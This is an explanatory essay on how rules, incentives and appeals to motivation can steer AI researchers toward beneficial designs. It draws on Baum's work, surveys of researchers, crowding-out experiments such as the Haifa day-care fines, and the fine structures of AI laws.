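# Steering AI Researchers Toward Beneficial Designs: Rules, Incentives and Motivation

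## Who shapes AI research and what they want to change

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is the design of computer systems for work that people would otherwise do using their own judgement, such as translating a text, reading an X-ray or ranking candidates for a post. AI researchers work in universities, companies and public institutes. Legislators, regulators, funders, university heads, conference organisers, journal editors, executives and investors set the conditions under which these researchers choose what to build. The term "decision maker" covers anyone with the power to set such conditions.

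Many decision makers want researchers to give more weight to AI's effects on society. The risk researcher Seth Baum described the aim in 2016 as AI that is safe and good for society, or "beneficial AI" for short. People disagree about what counts as good and how to achieve it. A parliament can forbid a design, a funder can pay for a different one, and a conference can require authors to write about the consequences of their work.

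### One project from idea to release

A hypothetical university group wants to build a model that screens job applicants. A model is a program that derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes.

The professor who leads the group and the doctoral student who will do most of the work choose the problem. They could train a model to predict whom past recruiters hired, to predict who performed well a year later, or to detect where recruiters treated similar applicants differently. These models would use much the same records but affect applicants very differently. Hardly anyone outside the group has to approve the choice, though the head of department, who decides on promotions, has some influence.

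Funding gives outsiders influence over the research. A public agency pays the student's salary on the advice of reviewers from the same field, and it can refuse the project or ask for a plan to deal with discrimination. A company that sells recruitment software offers extra money in return for early access to the results, and it can steer the work towards a version it could sell.

The group then needs old job applications as data, and an employer holds them. The employer decides what to share and on what terms, within the limits of data protection law. The university's ethics committee may also have to approve the use of personal records. The applicants usually take no part in these discussions.

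During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the data. The group decides what the training should optimise, but the university's computing centre or a commercial cloud provider controls the machines. The cost is modest for a small screening model, but for the largest models it determines who can take part at all. One respondent to the survey described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) wrote that "Only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs", the chips on which most training runs.

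When the group submits a paper, conference organisers set the rules and volunteer reviewers, mostly other researchers, judge it. An author who also works for a company may need her employer's permission. The group can then publish the model for anyone to use, license it to the software company or withhold it. The university's licensing office, the company's executives and the website that hosts the model can all influence what happens, and a regulator may restrict how employers use it. By then the main design choices were made a year or two ago, so a rule that applies only at release can block the model much more easily than improve it.

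According to MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (regulators, government leaders and standards bodies).

### Why a researcher's rewards can part from the public interest

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. An applicant whom the screening model wrongly rejects suffers such a harm. The researchers are rewarded through citations, which hiring and promotion committees count; scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models; and pay. These rewards don't necessarily fall when an applicant is harmed this way.

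Suppose the group ends up with two versions of its model. Version A makes the correct prediction in 90% of cases and shortlists 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Version B is right in 88% of cases and has a gap of 5 points. On a benchmark that records only accuracy, version A wins. A broader score could be

S = a − λg,

where a is accuracy, g is the gap, and λ is the number of points of accuracy that one would give up to narrow the gap by one point. With λ at zero, version A leads by 2 points. Version B overtakes it once λ exceeds 2/15, or about 0.13. A researcher whose career depends on the accuracy table has a reason to act as if λ were zero, whatever she privately thinks.

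An extrinsic measure is a constraint or incentive that someone imposes on researchers from outside, and it is meant to work even on those who do not share its aim. A constraint requires or forbids a choice. For example, a rule that the gap may not exceed 10 points excludes version A. An incentive rewards or penalises a choice but leaves it open. For example, a funder that ranks projects by S with λ at 0.2 puts version B ahead by 87 to 86. An intrinsic measure is meant to make researchers themselves want to pursue beneficial designs, so that the group would take the gap into account even if nobody asked it to. Baum held that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones.

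The interests of researchers and the public sometimes align. A model that fails in use can damage its makers' reputation, and an employer who fears a lawsuit may pay more for version B. Research can also have positive externalities. For example, a carefully built dataset for detecting bias helps every later group, though it may earn its makers little. At other times the conflict is open, as when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of racing recklessly to build systems they could not control, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

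### What researchers value, on paper and in surveys

How strong measures need to be depends on what researchers already care about, and their papers are one source of evidence. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 papers. These were the most cited from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, according to Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). The researchers labelled each sentence with the values it expressed, and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, notes that most sentences received several labels. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that in the study's 2021 preprint, performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, followed by building on earlier work.

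Birhane argues in the thesis that even a technical value such as accuracy is not politically neutral. *Making Intelligence* (2022) extends the point to benchmarks. In the screening model, for example, a test that leaves out the gap between men and women in effect sets λ to zero. The study covers only papers that appeared before 2022, so its findings are historical. It also describes what the field rewarded with citations, which may differ from what a typical researcher believed. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), a later attempt to find such values by computer, still left for future work the question of whether authors who express certain values collect more citations or grants.

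*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an older study by Dreksler, Horowitz, Dafoe and others, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two top conferences. A strong majority wanted institutions to review work for possible harms before publication. Two much larger surveys appeared in 2026, one by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) and the other by AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. The AI Impacts survey is the fourth in a series, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives its results.

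| | UCL (O’Donovan and colleagues) | AI Impacts (via Portfolio) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | June–July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Population | Authors of AI papers in an online preprint archive, 2020–2024 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals in 2023 |
| Invitations | 99,516 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 7,595 begun, 5,318 completed | 2,052 |
| Answers in the analysis | 4,260 | 1,580 |

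The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who began the questionnaire. The responses it analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations, so AI Impacts' *FAQ* on survey methods gives the rate as 4%. The response rate for AI Impacts' own survey was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round.

With so few replies, it matters a good deal who chose to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates this. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees put the chance of catastrophe at 50.5% on average, while researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey averaged 16.2% on a similar question. AI Impacts tries to limit such effects by paying respondents and leaving risk out of the invitation. It also found that 2023 respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole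 group. This is fairly good evidence that the result was not produced by people already strongly worried about AI.

The UCL team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), while 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts instead asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

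These results are compatible, since a person can assign a 10% chance to a catastrophe and still worry more about fraud next year. The dispute is over which questions are worth asking. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions in the 2023 round took the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts may be unreliable, but replies that every policy rests on some guess about the future and that the answers at least refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

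The less famous survey questions are more useful to anyone who wants to steer research. Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts, and a majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. In AI Impacts' survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Views on the pace of development over the next five years were split, with 34% favouring a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Most researchers would therefore probably welcome money for safety research, but they would be divided over legislation to slow development.

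Opinion may have moved since 2024. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. The poll is weak evidence of a shift, because even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

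AI researchers also express a good deal of optimism alongside their concern. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise two other recent surveys. In one, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. In the other, which surveyed 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a disputed term that roughly means AI with the full range of human abilities.

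All this evidence is thinnest for company researchers, whose influence in the field has grown. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. AI Impacts thinks its sample underrepresents the leading companies, which publish less and less at the venues where it found its respondents.

### What "beneficial" has meant

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published 23 principles for AI from a conference at Asilomar, California. The first is that the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) collected reactions to this principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin agreed with the goal but found "beneficial" unclear, because it means different things to different people and few projects benefit everybody. John Havens, who led an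 ethics programme at the engineering association IEEE, liked the word for much the same reason, since anyone who uses it has to say who benefits and what takes priority. The AI researcher Susan Craw thought "undirected" odd and suggested that beneficial research would be a better-defined goal than beneficial intelligence.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces an older, broader usage to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who in the 2000s described a "Friendly AI" whose actions would on the whole benefit humanity. The paper distinguishes this from alignment, which means that a system behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group. The screening model could be perfectly aligned with an employer who prefers young men, but few people outside that firm would call it beneficial.

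Lin's difficulty arises even in the small example. Some critics of version A would want equal shortlisting rates for men and women. Others would want equal error rates, so that qualified women and men are equally likely to be wrongly rejected. A model generally cannot satisfy both demands when the two groups of applicants differ in qualifications. The question of who may settle such disputes involves academic freedom as well as ethics. But a decision maker must adopt a definition before choosing a measure, and people who reject that definition will judge the measure a failure even if it works as intended.

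A measure meant to steer research does not always work. Suppose a conference begins to require a paragraph on social consequences. The group writes that its model could disadvantage women and submits version A as before, so applicants will face the same model. The requirement would have produced a research change if the group had switched to version B (trained on job performance instead of recruiters' past decisions), withheld the model from the software company or taken up another problem. A research change is a change in data, methods, procedures, release or choice of project, not just in how a paper describes them. It can still be a change for the worse, but a measure that produces none leaves the systems as they were.

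The same test applies to laws, grant conditions and ethics courses, and it requires comparing what researchers do with what they would have done anyway. Opinion surveys cannot supply that comparison. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves call for research into how researchers' values connect with the systems that eventually result.

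## Baum's two kinds of measure, and how outside pressure affects motivation

Engineers have to work out what a safe and beneficial AI system would look like, and somebody has to make sure researchers build it. Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) deals only with the second problem. Few people had studied it when the paper first appeared online in *AI & Society* in September 2016, so Baum drew his examples from better-researched fields such as environmental protection.

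### Constraints and incentives

Baum starts with extrinsic measures. Decision makers who use them generally assume that researchers would otherwise choose a worse design, since people don't need a rule to do what they already want to do. Decision makers therefore also need ways to check who complies and punish those who don't.

Checking can be laborious. Suppose a regulator adopts the rule from the job-screening example, under which the shortlisting rates of men and women may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The regulator needs the shortlists, the sex of every applicant and the legal power to demand both. Whoever sells version A, with its gap of 20 points, has a strong incentive to obstruct the check. Baum notes that this is less of a problem with rewards, because AI groups are likely to seek them. A funder that offers a prize for narrow gaps still has to verify the results, since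 applicants have a reason to exaggerate them, but it can wait for groups to apply.

Incentives can provoke a backlash just as constraints can, even though they seem gentler. Baum's example is pollution taxes in the United States. Environmentalists long promoted these taxes, which let a firm pollute if it pays, in the hope of winning over industries that objected to outright limits. Industry has largely succeeded in avoiding the taxes as well. An AI company could likewise lobby as hard against a fee on risky models as against a ban.

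Penalties for finished systems have another weakness. Baum points out that if an AI system caused a catastrophe, perhaps no penalty could make up for the damage, and in the extreme case nobody would be left alive to impose one. Even if people survived, the damage could exceed what the company is able to pay. Incentives for the most dangerous systems would therefore have to apply during the research, before the system is finished.

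Social sanctions are harder to classify. Baum counts researchers' refusal to work with the makers of a harmful system as an extrinsic incentive, because it imposes a social penalty on the makers from outside. But colleagues who see this may come to think that such work is wrong, which changes their own motives too. The two categories are therefore best understood as two ways of changing behaviour, and a single measure can work in both ways.

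### Dogs, flags and the reactions of researchers

Baum thinks that people's reaction to a rule can decide whether it works. He writes that laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. At the other extreme, some people believe that a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, because it would become a protest against the suppression of free speech.

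Both examples are plausible, but Baum gives little evidence for them. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) confirms part of the dog example for Israel. The fine there for leaving droppings was 360 shekels, almost five times the fine for illegal parking, but nobody enforced it. The paper doesn't report how many owners cleaned up. The flag example is a prediction about an amendment that does not exist.

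Baum cites two legal scholars whose work helps to explain how an unenforced law could matter. Cass Sunstein, in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), argued that lawmakers use laws partly to make statements about proper conduct, and that these statements can shift social norms. Robert Cooter, in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (2000), distinguished expression, deterrence and internalisation, of which only deterrence depends on official enforcement. A dog owner who cleans up after her dog because she fears a fine is responding to deterrence. If she cleans up because the law has shown that her neighbours expect it and has given them the confidence to complain, the effect is expressive. She has internalised the norm once she cleans up even when nobody is watching.

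An expressive effect is harder to achieve in AI research. Anyone can see a dog foul the pavement, and the people who see it are also the people it affects. A job applicant cannot see what a screening model was trained to predict and seldom learns why she was rejected. The developer's own colleagues are best placed to object, because they know what the model optimises. A law that changed those colleagues' view of what is acceptable might therefore work with little inspection, but one that relied on complaints from applicants probably would not.

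As in the flag example, a ban on publishing a certain kind of model could prompt researchers who regard openness as a scientific duty to publish one in protest. Quiet evasion is more likely in most cases. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises Baum's worry as the risk that regulations make AI researchers look for ways around them. For instance, a group might move its work to another country or describe a forbidden design in terms that the rule does not cover.

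Everitt and his co-authors also say Baum believes intrinsic measures are more likely to be effective than extrinsic ones. Baum is more cautious in his abstract, where he rates intrinsic measures at least as highly as extrinsic ones. He adds that intrinsic factors can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. This second point is more useful to a decision maker, who will often have only extrinsic measures available.

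### Measures aimed directly at motives

The last part of Baum's scheme is what he calls dedicated intrinsic measures. Communities can cultivate norms in favour of beneficial AI, send messages through people whom researchers respect, frame those messages attractively and stigmatise harmful work. Everitt and his co-authors add some detail from the paper. Baum wanted AI researchers to form groups and hold conferences that openly promote safe AI. He advised against describing advanced AI as a winner-takes-all race, because a race that sacrificed safety would probably produce a very unsafe system. He also suggested asking researchers to declare publicly that they care about safety and reminding them when they fall short, since the discomfort of being inconsistent might lead them to believe what they had said.

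Baum's two kinds of measure can overlap. For example, he proposed enlisting car manufacturers and the military as allies, because both want AI that is safe to use. Everitt and his co-authors explain that AI researchers would want to satisfy these organisations to get funding and research opportunities. Those benefits are an incentive, even if they come from a partner the researcher would like to please.

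### Does a reward weaken the motive?

A rule works better when people agree with it. A greater concern is crowding out, in which a payment or penalty weakens a person's own motive to do something. Rewarding safety work could then reduce the amount researchers do.

This was an odd idea in the psychology of the 1960s. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, recall that the field was dominated by behaviourists, who explained actions by the rewards and punishments that followed them. In their view, a reward made an action more likely, and they saw little need for a separate inner motive that rewards might damage.

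The psychologist Edward Deci tested the idea with students and a wooden puzzle, the Soma cube. Progress Focused's *Classic research Edward Deci (1971)* (2020) describes the experiment. The students first solved puzzles and indicated that they really liked them. Deci then promised some of them money for each puzzle they solved, while the others continued without pay. Finally, the students could do as they pleased for a period. Any who kept working on the puzzle then, with no money at stake, presumably did so for its own sake, and this kind of free choice has since become a standard measure of intrinsic motivation. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), Deci concluded that money tended to lower the students' motivation, while praise and positive feedback tended to raise it.

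Many experiments followed, and Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, pooled 128 studies. They expressed the effects as

d = (average with reward − average without reward) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. The table gives their results for what people did when they were free to choose.

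| What people received | d |
|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 |
| A reward for completing it | −0.36 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the people who received nothing. This is a moderate effect, and many rewarded people remain more motivated than the typical unrewarded person. Rewards affected people's reported interest less than their behavior, with a d of −0.15 for rewards for working on a task and −0.17 for rewards for completing it. Tangible rewards also tended to reduce children's motivation more than college students', which is a reason for caution about applying the figures to working scientists.

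Other psychologists have contested this research from early on. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, discussed several methodological problems with Deci's experiments. Cameron and Pierce (1994) concluded from a meta-analysis that the undermining effect was minimal and largely irrelevant to education policy. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that this analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions wrong, but acknowledged that the finding had been highly controversial since 1971. Since specialists who pool experiments on the same question disagree this much, the estimated size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on how they pool them. Its direction seems better established for tangible rewards that people expect.

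These experiments also measure something narrower than Baum had in mind. Psychologists call people intrinsically motivated when they do something because they enjoy the activity itself. Baum's intrinsic measures are meant to make researchers want beneficial AI, and a researcher may want that while finding the necessary tests tedious. Her motive is closer to duty than to enjoyment. Payment could affect duty and enjoyment differently, so evidence about obligations is more relevant here.

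### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence of that sort comes from Gneezy and Rustichini, who studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract specified no penalty. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were ten or more minutes late. The other four had no fine and served as a comparison group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

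Averaging the published figures for the individual centres gives the following numbers of late pickups per centre and week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres, which had about 34 children each. Late pickups went from one a week for every four children to one for every two, and they did not return to their earlier level after the fine ended.

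Many readers attribute this to crowding out. Before the fine, parents hurried because it was wrong to keep a teacher waiting. Afterwards they could regard the extra time as a cheap service, since a babysitter in Israel charged 10 shekels for 30 to 40 minutes. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) give this account in *La construction d’une sanction* and add that a destroyed motive is very hard to rebuild.

In Gneezy and Rustichini's own formal model, parents do not know at first what will happen if they are late too often. The manager is either severe, and able to exclude a child, or mild, and able only to impose a fine. Parents think each equally likely, so they limit their delays. Once the manager brings in a small fine, they have reason to believe that nothing worse will follow. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, as parents tested how the centre would respond.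 It would also explain why lateness did not fall after the fine ended, since removing it gave parents no new reason to fear exclusion. On this account, their sense of duty need not have changed.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Imagine a regulator that plans a small fixed fine for AI companies that skip a safety test. If fines crowd out a sense of duty, the regulator should perhaps drop the fine and appeal to the companies' engineers instead. If a small fine shows companies that the regulator is mild, the regulator should keep the power to shut a project down and make sure everybody knows it has that power.

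Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. At the suggestion of a colleague, Rubinstein, they also got the managers to agree that he could telephone them and ask about the study. Lateness again rose in the six centres with the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The new study also followed individual families, and the increase was larger among those that had already been late more often. This counts slightly against the crowding-out account if habitual latecomers had the weakest sense of duty to lose, though punctual families may have had less use for the extra time.

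A later attempt to reproduce the result with a survey failed. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the day-care situation to people on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their expected lateness returned to its original level when the fine ended. Metcalf and colleagues also looked for the shift in moral and social concerns that crowding out would require, but did not find it. They acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. People may well predict that a fine would deter them and then still arrive late, so the survey does not refute the Haifa result, but the popular explanation of that result looks weaker.

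Penalties often do deter people. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. The fine for this offence in Israel was 1,000 shekels at the time of the day-care study, a hundred times what the late parents paid. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine backfires, and they accept that a very large one would probably have ended the delays. The risk of backfiring seems to lie with small penalties where people were already complying mostly because of conscience or an unspoken threat.

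### Illustration: a bonus that backfires

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher values a month of safety work at 9 units, counting only her own reasons for doing it. She values what she gives up, mostly papers she could have written instead, at 8 units. She does the work because it leaves her 1 unit better off.

Her university then offers a bonus worth 1 unit. What had been a matter of conscience now looks to her like a badly paid extra task, and her own valuation falls to 6. The work and the bonus together are worth 7, which is less than the cost, so she stops. She will do the work if

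v − k + b ≥ c,

where v is her original valuation, k is what the offer takes away from it, b is the bonus and c is the cost. With v = 9, k = 3 and c = 8, the bonus must reach 2 before she resumes. It must reach 3 before she is as well off as she was without any bonus. If the university later cancels the scheme and her valuation stays at 6, she stops again, much as the Haifa parents stayed late.

Under this formula, a bonus backfires only if k exceeds b plus the margin v − c. Here the margin and the bonus are both 1, so the offer must reduce motive by more than 2 units to backfire. A colleague who valued the work at 15 would carry on anyway. The risk is greatest for people who were barely willing to do the work, and for them a small bonus is riskier than a large one, provided that k does not grow with the payment.

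A decision maker must also consider researchers with little motive to lose. Suppose another colleague values the work at 5, and the bonus doesn't change how much she values it. At a bonus of 1, she doesn't take up the work and the first researcher stops doing it. At 2, the first researcher returns. At 3, both do the work, and the university pays 6 units in total to gain one researcher, because it now also pays the one who used to do the work without a bonus.

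Deschamps and Pénin cite field evidence of a similar pattern. Studies of blood donation in the early 1970s found that moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered, while larger payments increased it again. Gneezy and Rustichini found a comparable effect among children collecting money for charity, and summed up their advice in the title "Pay enough or don't pay at all". In Switzerland, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) found citizens less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when offered money for it.

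### When a rule strengthens a motive

Outside pressure can also have the opposite effect, which economists call crowding in. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a penalty for late pickups at its 32 municipal children's centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin report that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40%.

They name three differences from Haifa. First, the town had consulted the people affected, including parents who sat in a working group. Second, it justified the penalty to parents by the trouble that delays caused the staff, and said little about the cost. Third, the penalty grew with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. The first two features could plausibly make parents feel the obligation more strongly. The threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's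 model just as well, because parents in Asnières knew they could face worse than a fine.

The French figures don't show which feature mattered, because the town changed everything at once, and Deschamps and Pénin compare one year with the year before, with no comparison group of similar centres without a penalty. Parents in Asnières were also late less often to begin with. Deschamps and Pénin estimate that they were late for 0.6% of pickups before the penalty, while the same calculation for the six Haifa centres gives nearly 5%. A strong norm of punctuality may be easier to reinforce than a weak one.

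Deschamps and Pénin give a convincing reason why a penalty might protect a norm. Parents try to be on time partly because they believe that other parents do the same. If they see some families arriving late without being penalized, they may start arriving late too. Penalizing the few who ignore the norm can therefore help keep most parents willing to follow it.

This argument applies fairly well to AI research. Suppose the rivals of the researcher who values safety work at 9 skip it and publish first. She now loses 10 instead of 8 by spending a month on it, so she gives it up, although she cares about it as much as before. A rule that binds every group brings her loss back to 8, and she needed that rule to act on the motive she already had. Using extrinsic measures therefore does not always mean assuming that researchers are unwilling.

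A sanction can also spread distrust. According to Deschamps and Pénin, Mulder and colleagues (2006) found in laboratory games that sanctions could markedly reduce cooperation when players began with high trust in one another, because players took the sanctions as a sign that others were not inclined to cooperate. Deschamps and Pénin also cite Fehr and Gächter, who thought penalties more likely than rewards to damage a person's own motives, since people often take a reward as encouragement. The effect of a new rule therefore depends largely on how researchers understand it. An inspectorate that treats staff as suspects may do harm in a laboratory where they already check one another's work carefully, but it may come as a relief where everyone fears that competitors are cutting corners.

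### How far the evidence reaches

Baum tested none of his claims on AI researchers. The studies he cites deal with matters such as environmental protection and tax compliance, and one of them used people's discomfort at their own inconsistency to encourage them to save water. These studies are reasonable sources of ideas about what might work, but much weaker evidence about how strongly AI researchers would respond, or in which direction.

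An AI researcher who spends months on safety tests may lose a publication, a promotion or a contract to a competitor, whereas someone who takes shorter showers loses only a little comfort, and no competitor gains from it. Researchers also seldom decide alone. A doctoral student may feel strongly obliged to run a test but skip it because her professor or employer wants the result this week. Strengthening the motivation of someone who doesn't control the decision may cause more discomfort than change in the research.

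Researchers seem to have motives that a clumsy measure could damage, since most respondents in the UCL survey accepted that AI's creators are responsible for its effects. The survey did not measure how much time or money they would give up, which one would need to know to estimate the margin v − c. A direct test would not be hard to run. A conference could offer a random half of its authors a small prize for an extra safety check, withdraw the prize the following year, and count the checks in both groups each year.

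Until somebody does this, Baum's central claim is well supported only in its modest form, which is that inner motives can decide whether an outside measure works. This probably happened in a few settings. The evidence does not support a general preference for persuasion over rules, and the red-light study is a good reason not to adopt one.

### Building AI for its own sake or for society

Baum returned to motives in a second paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which tried to settle a dispute within AI. One camp wanted attention for the long-term prospect of radically transformative systems, and another considered this a distraction from present harms such as discrimination. Baum argued that a different division mattered more, between "intellectualists", who hold that people should develop AI for its own sake, as an intellectual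 achievement, and "societalists", who hold that people should develop it for its impacts on society.

Baum traced the intellectualist attitude to the ordinary norms of science. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges funding proposals by intellectual merit and broader impacts, and scientists often regard the second criterion as less important. Many researchers with a computer science background think their job is to advance the technology and leave its social effects to somebody else. Baum wanted to replace this norm with one that the AI researcher Stuart Russell had called for, which makes concern for consequences part of "how practitioners define what they do".

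The two attitudes can coexist in one person. Baum stressed that a societalist may do intellectually ambitious work and earn a good reputation by traditional standards. He also cited a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, on technical ways to avoid unintended harm from AI systems, as research that serves both near-term and long-term AI. According to Amodei, people on both sides of that debate had praised it. Such problems might also attract both intellectualists, because they are hard, and societalists, because they matter.

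The distinction suggests that the same bonus will affect researchers differently. An intellectualist who enjoys a safety problem resembles Deci's students, and payment might spoil her enjoyment. If the problem bores her, she has no enjoyment for a bonus to crowd out, so it can only help. The societalist is more like a punctual parent in Haifa. She may resent being paid for what she does out of conscience, or she may welcome the bonus as a sign that her employer takes the work seriously. These are extrapolations, since neither Baum nor the psychologists compared the two groups.

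Baum claimed that changing norms would make more researchers available to work on beneficial designs and policies, and that fewer would push back against such work. He thought the norms might also last, which would help with AI that is still far off. A rule about a particular technique may become obsolete along with the technique, whereas researchers who care about consequences would bring that concern to whatever they build next. He compared such norms with those against slavery, racism and sexism, which have endured although all three persist, and with the slow advance of interdisciplinary research in universities. He also hoped that a strong enough norm would persuade some AI experts to give up a high salary and work for the government.

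The comparisons are suggestive, but they are drawn from norms that succeeded, and including norms that faded would make the prospect look less certain. Baum also assumed, without testing it, that AI tends to have better effects when more researchers aim for good ones. He called this assumption reasonable, but it could fail if well-meaning researchers misjudge the consequences of their work, or if they disagree so deeply about what benefits society that they work against each other.

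## Laws and binding rules

A legal duty applies to researchers whether or not they agree with its aim, but several people have to act before it changes a design. Legislators define the duty, such as the screening example's 10-point limit on the gap between men and women. An inspector, an auditor or an injured person has to notice a breach, and a regulator or court has to penalise it. The developer then decides how to respond.

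Lawmakers have little control over that response. The company that sells version A of the screening model, with its 20-point gap, could make the design change the legislators wanted by replacing it with version B. It could also keep version A and pay the fine, sell it in another country, or pad each shortlist with women the employer never intends to interview.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

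p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If that provider could gain €90 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing its model earlier, the fine would deter it only if detection were at least 15% likely, since 0.15 × 600 = 90.

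This calculation overstates the law's deterrent effect, because it assumes the maximum fine of 3%. If the Commission usually imposed a third of the maximum, the fine would be €200 million, and the chance of detection would have to be 45% for the fine to deter a breach. If an early release were worth €700 million because a rival was about to take the market, even certain detection and the full fine would not deter it. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which takes away the sales that made the breach attractive. That power probably matters more than the fine when companies are racing to release models.

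A legislature can raise a fine by amending one number, but raising p, the chance of being caught, is harder because it takes inspectors who understand how developers train and test models and who have the right to see the records. Drivers in the Israeli red-light study responded to both the fine and the chance of being caught. However, running a red light is easier to detect than skipping a risk assessment, because a camera can record the car, while nobody outside the company can see that an assessment never took place.

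American state laws set much lower fines. The maximum under SB 53, California's main AI safety law, is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Only developers with revenue above $500 million face this penalty, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a company gains $90 million from a breach, a single $1 million fine will not deter it, even if detection is certain. As with the late parents in Haifa, a small known penalty could even reassure a company that nothing worse will follow. These laws therefore depend heavily on publicity and on the prospect that an official finding will help others sue.

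### Research and products under the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development of any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Companies benefit from the second exemption as much as universities do. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply in both cases.

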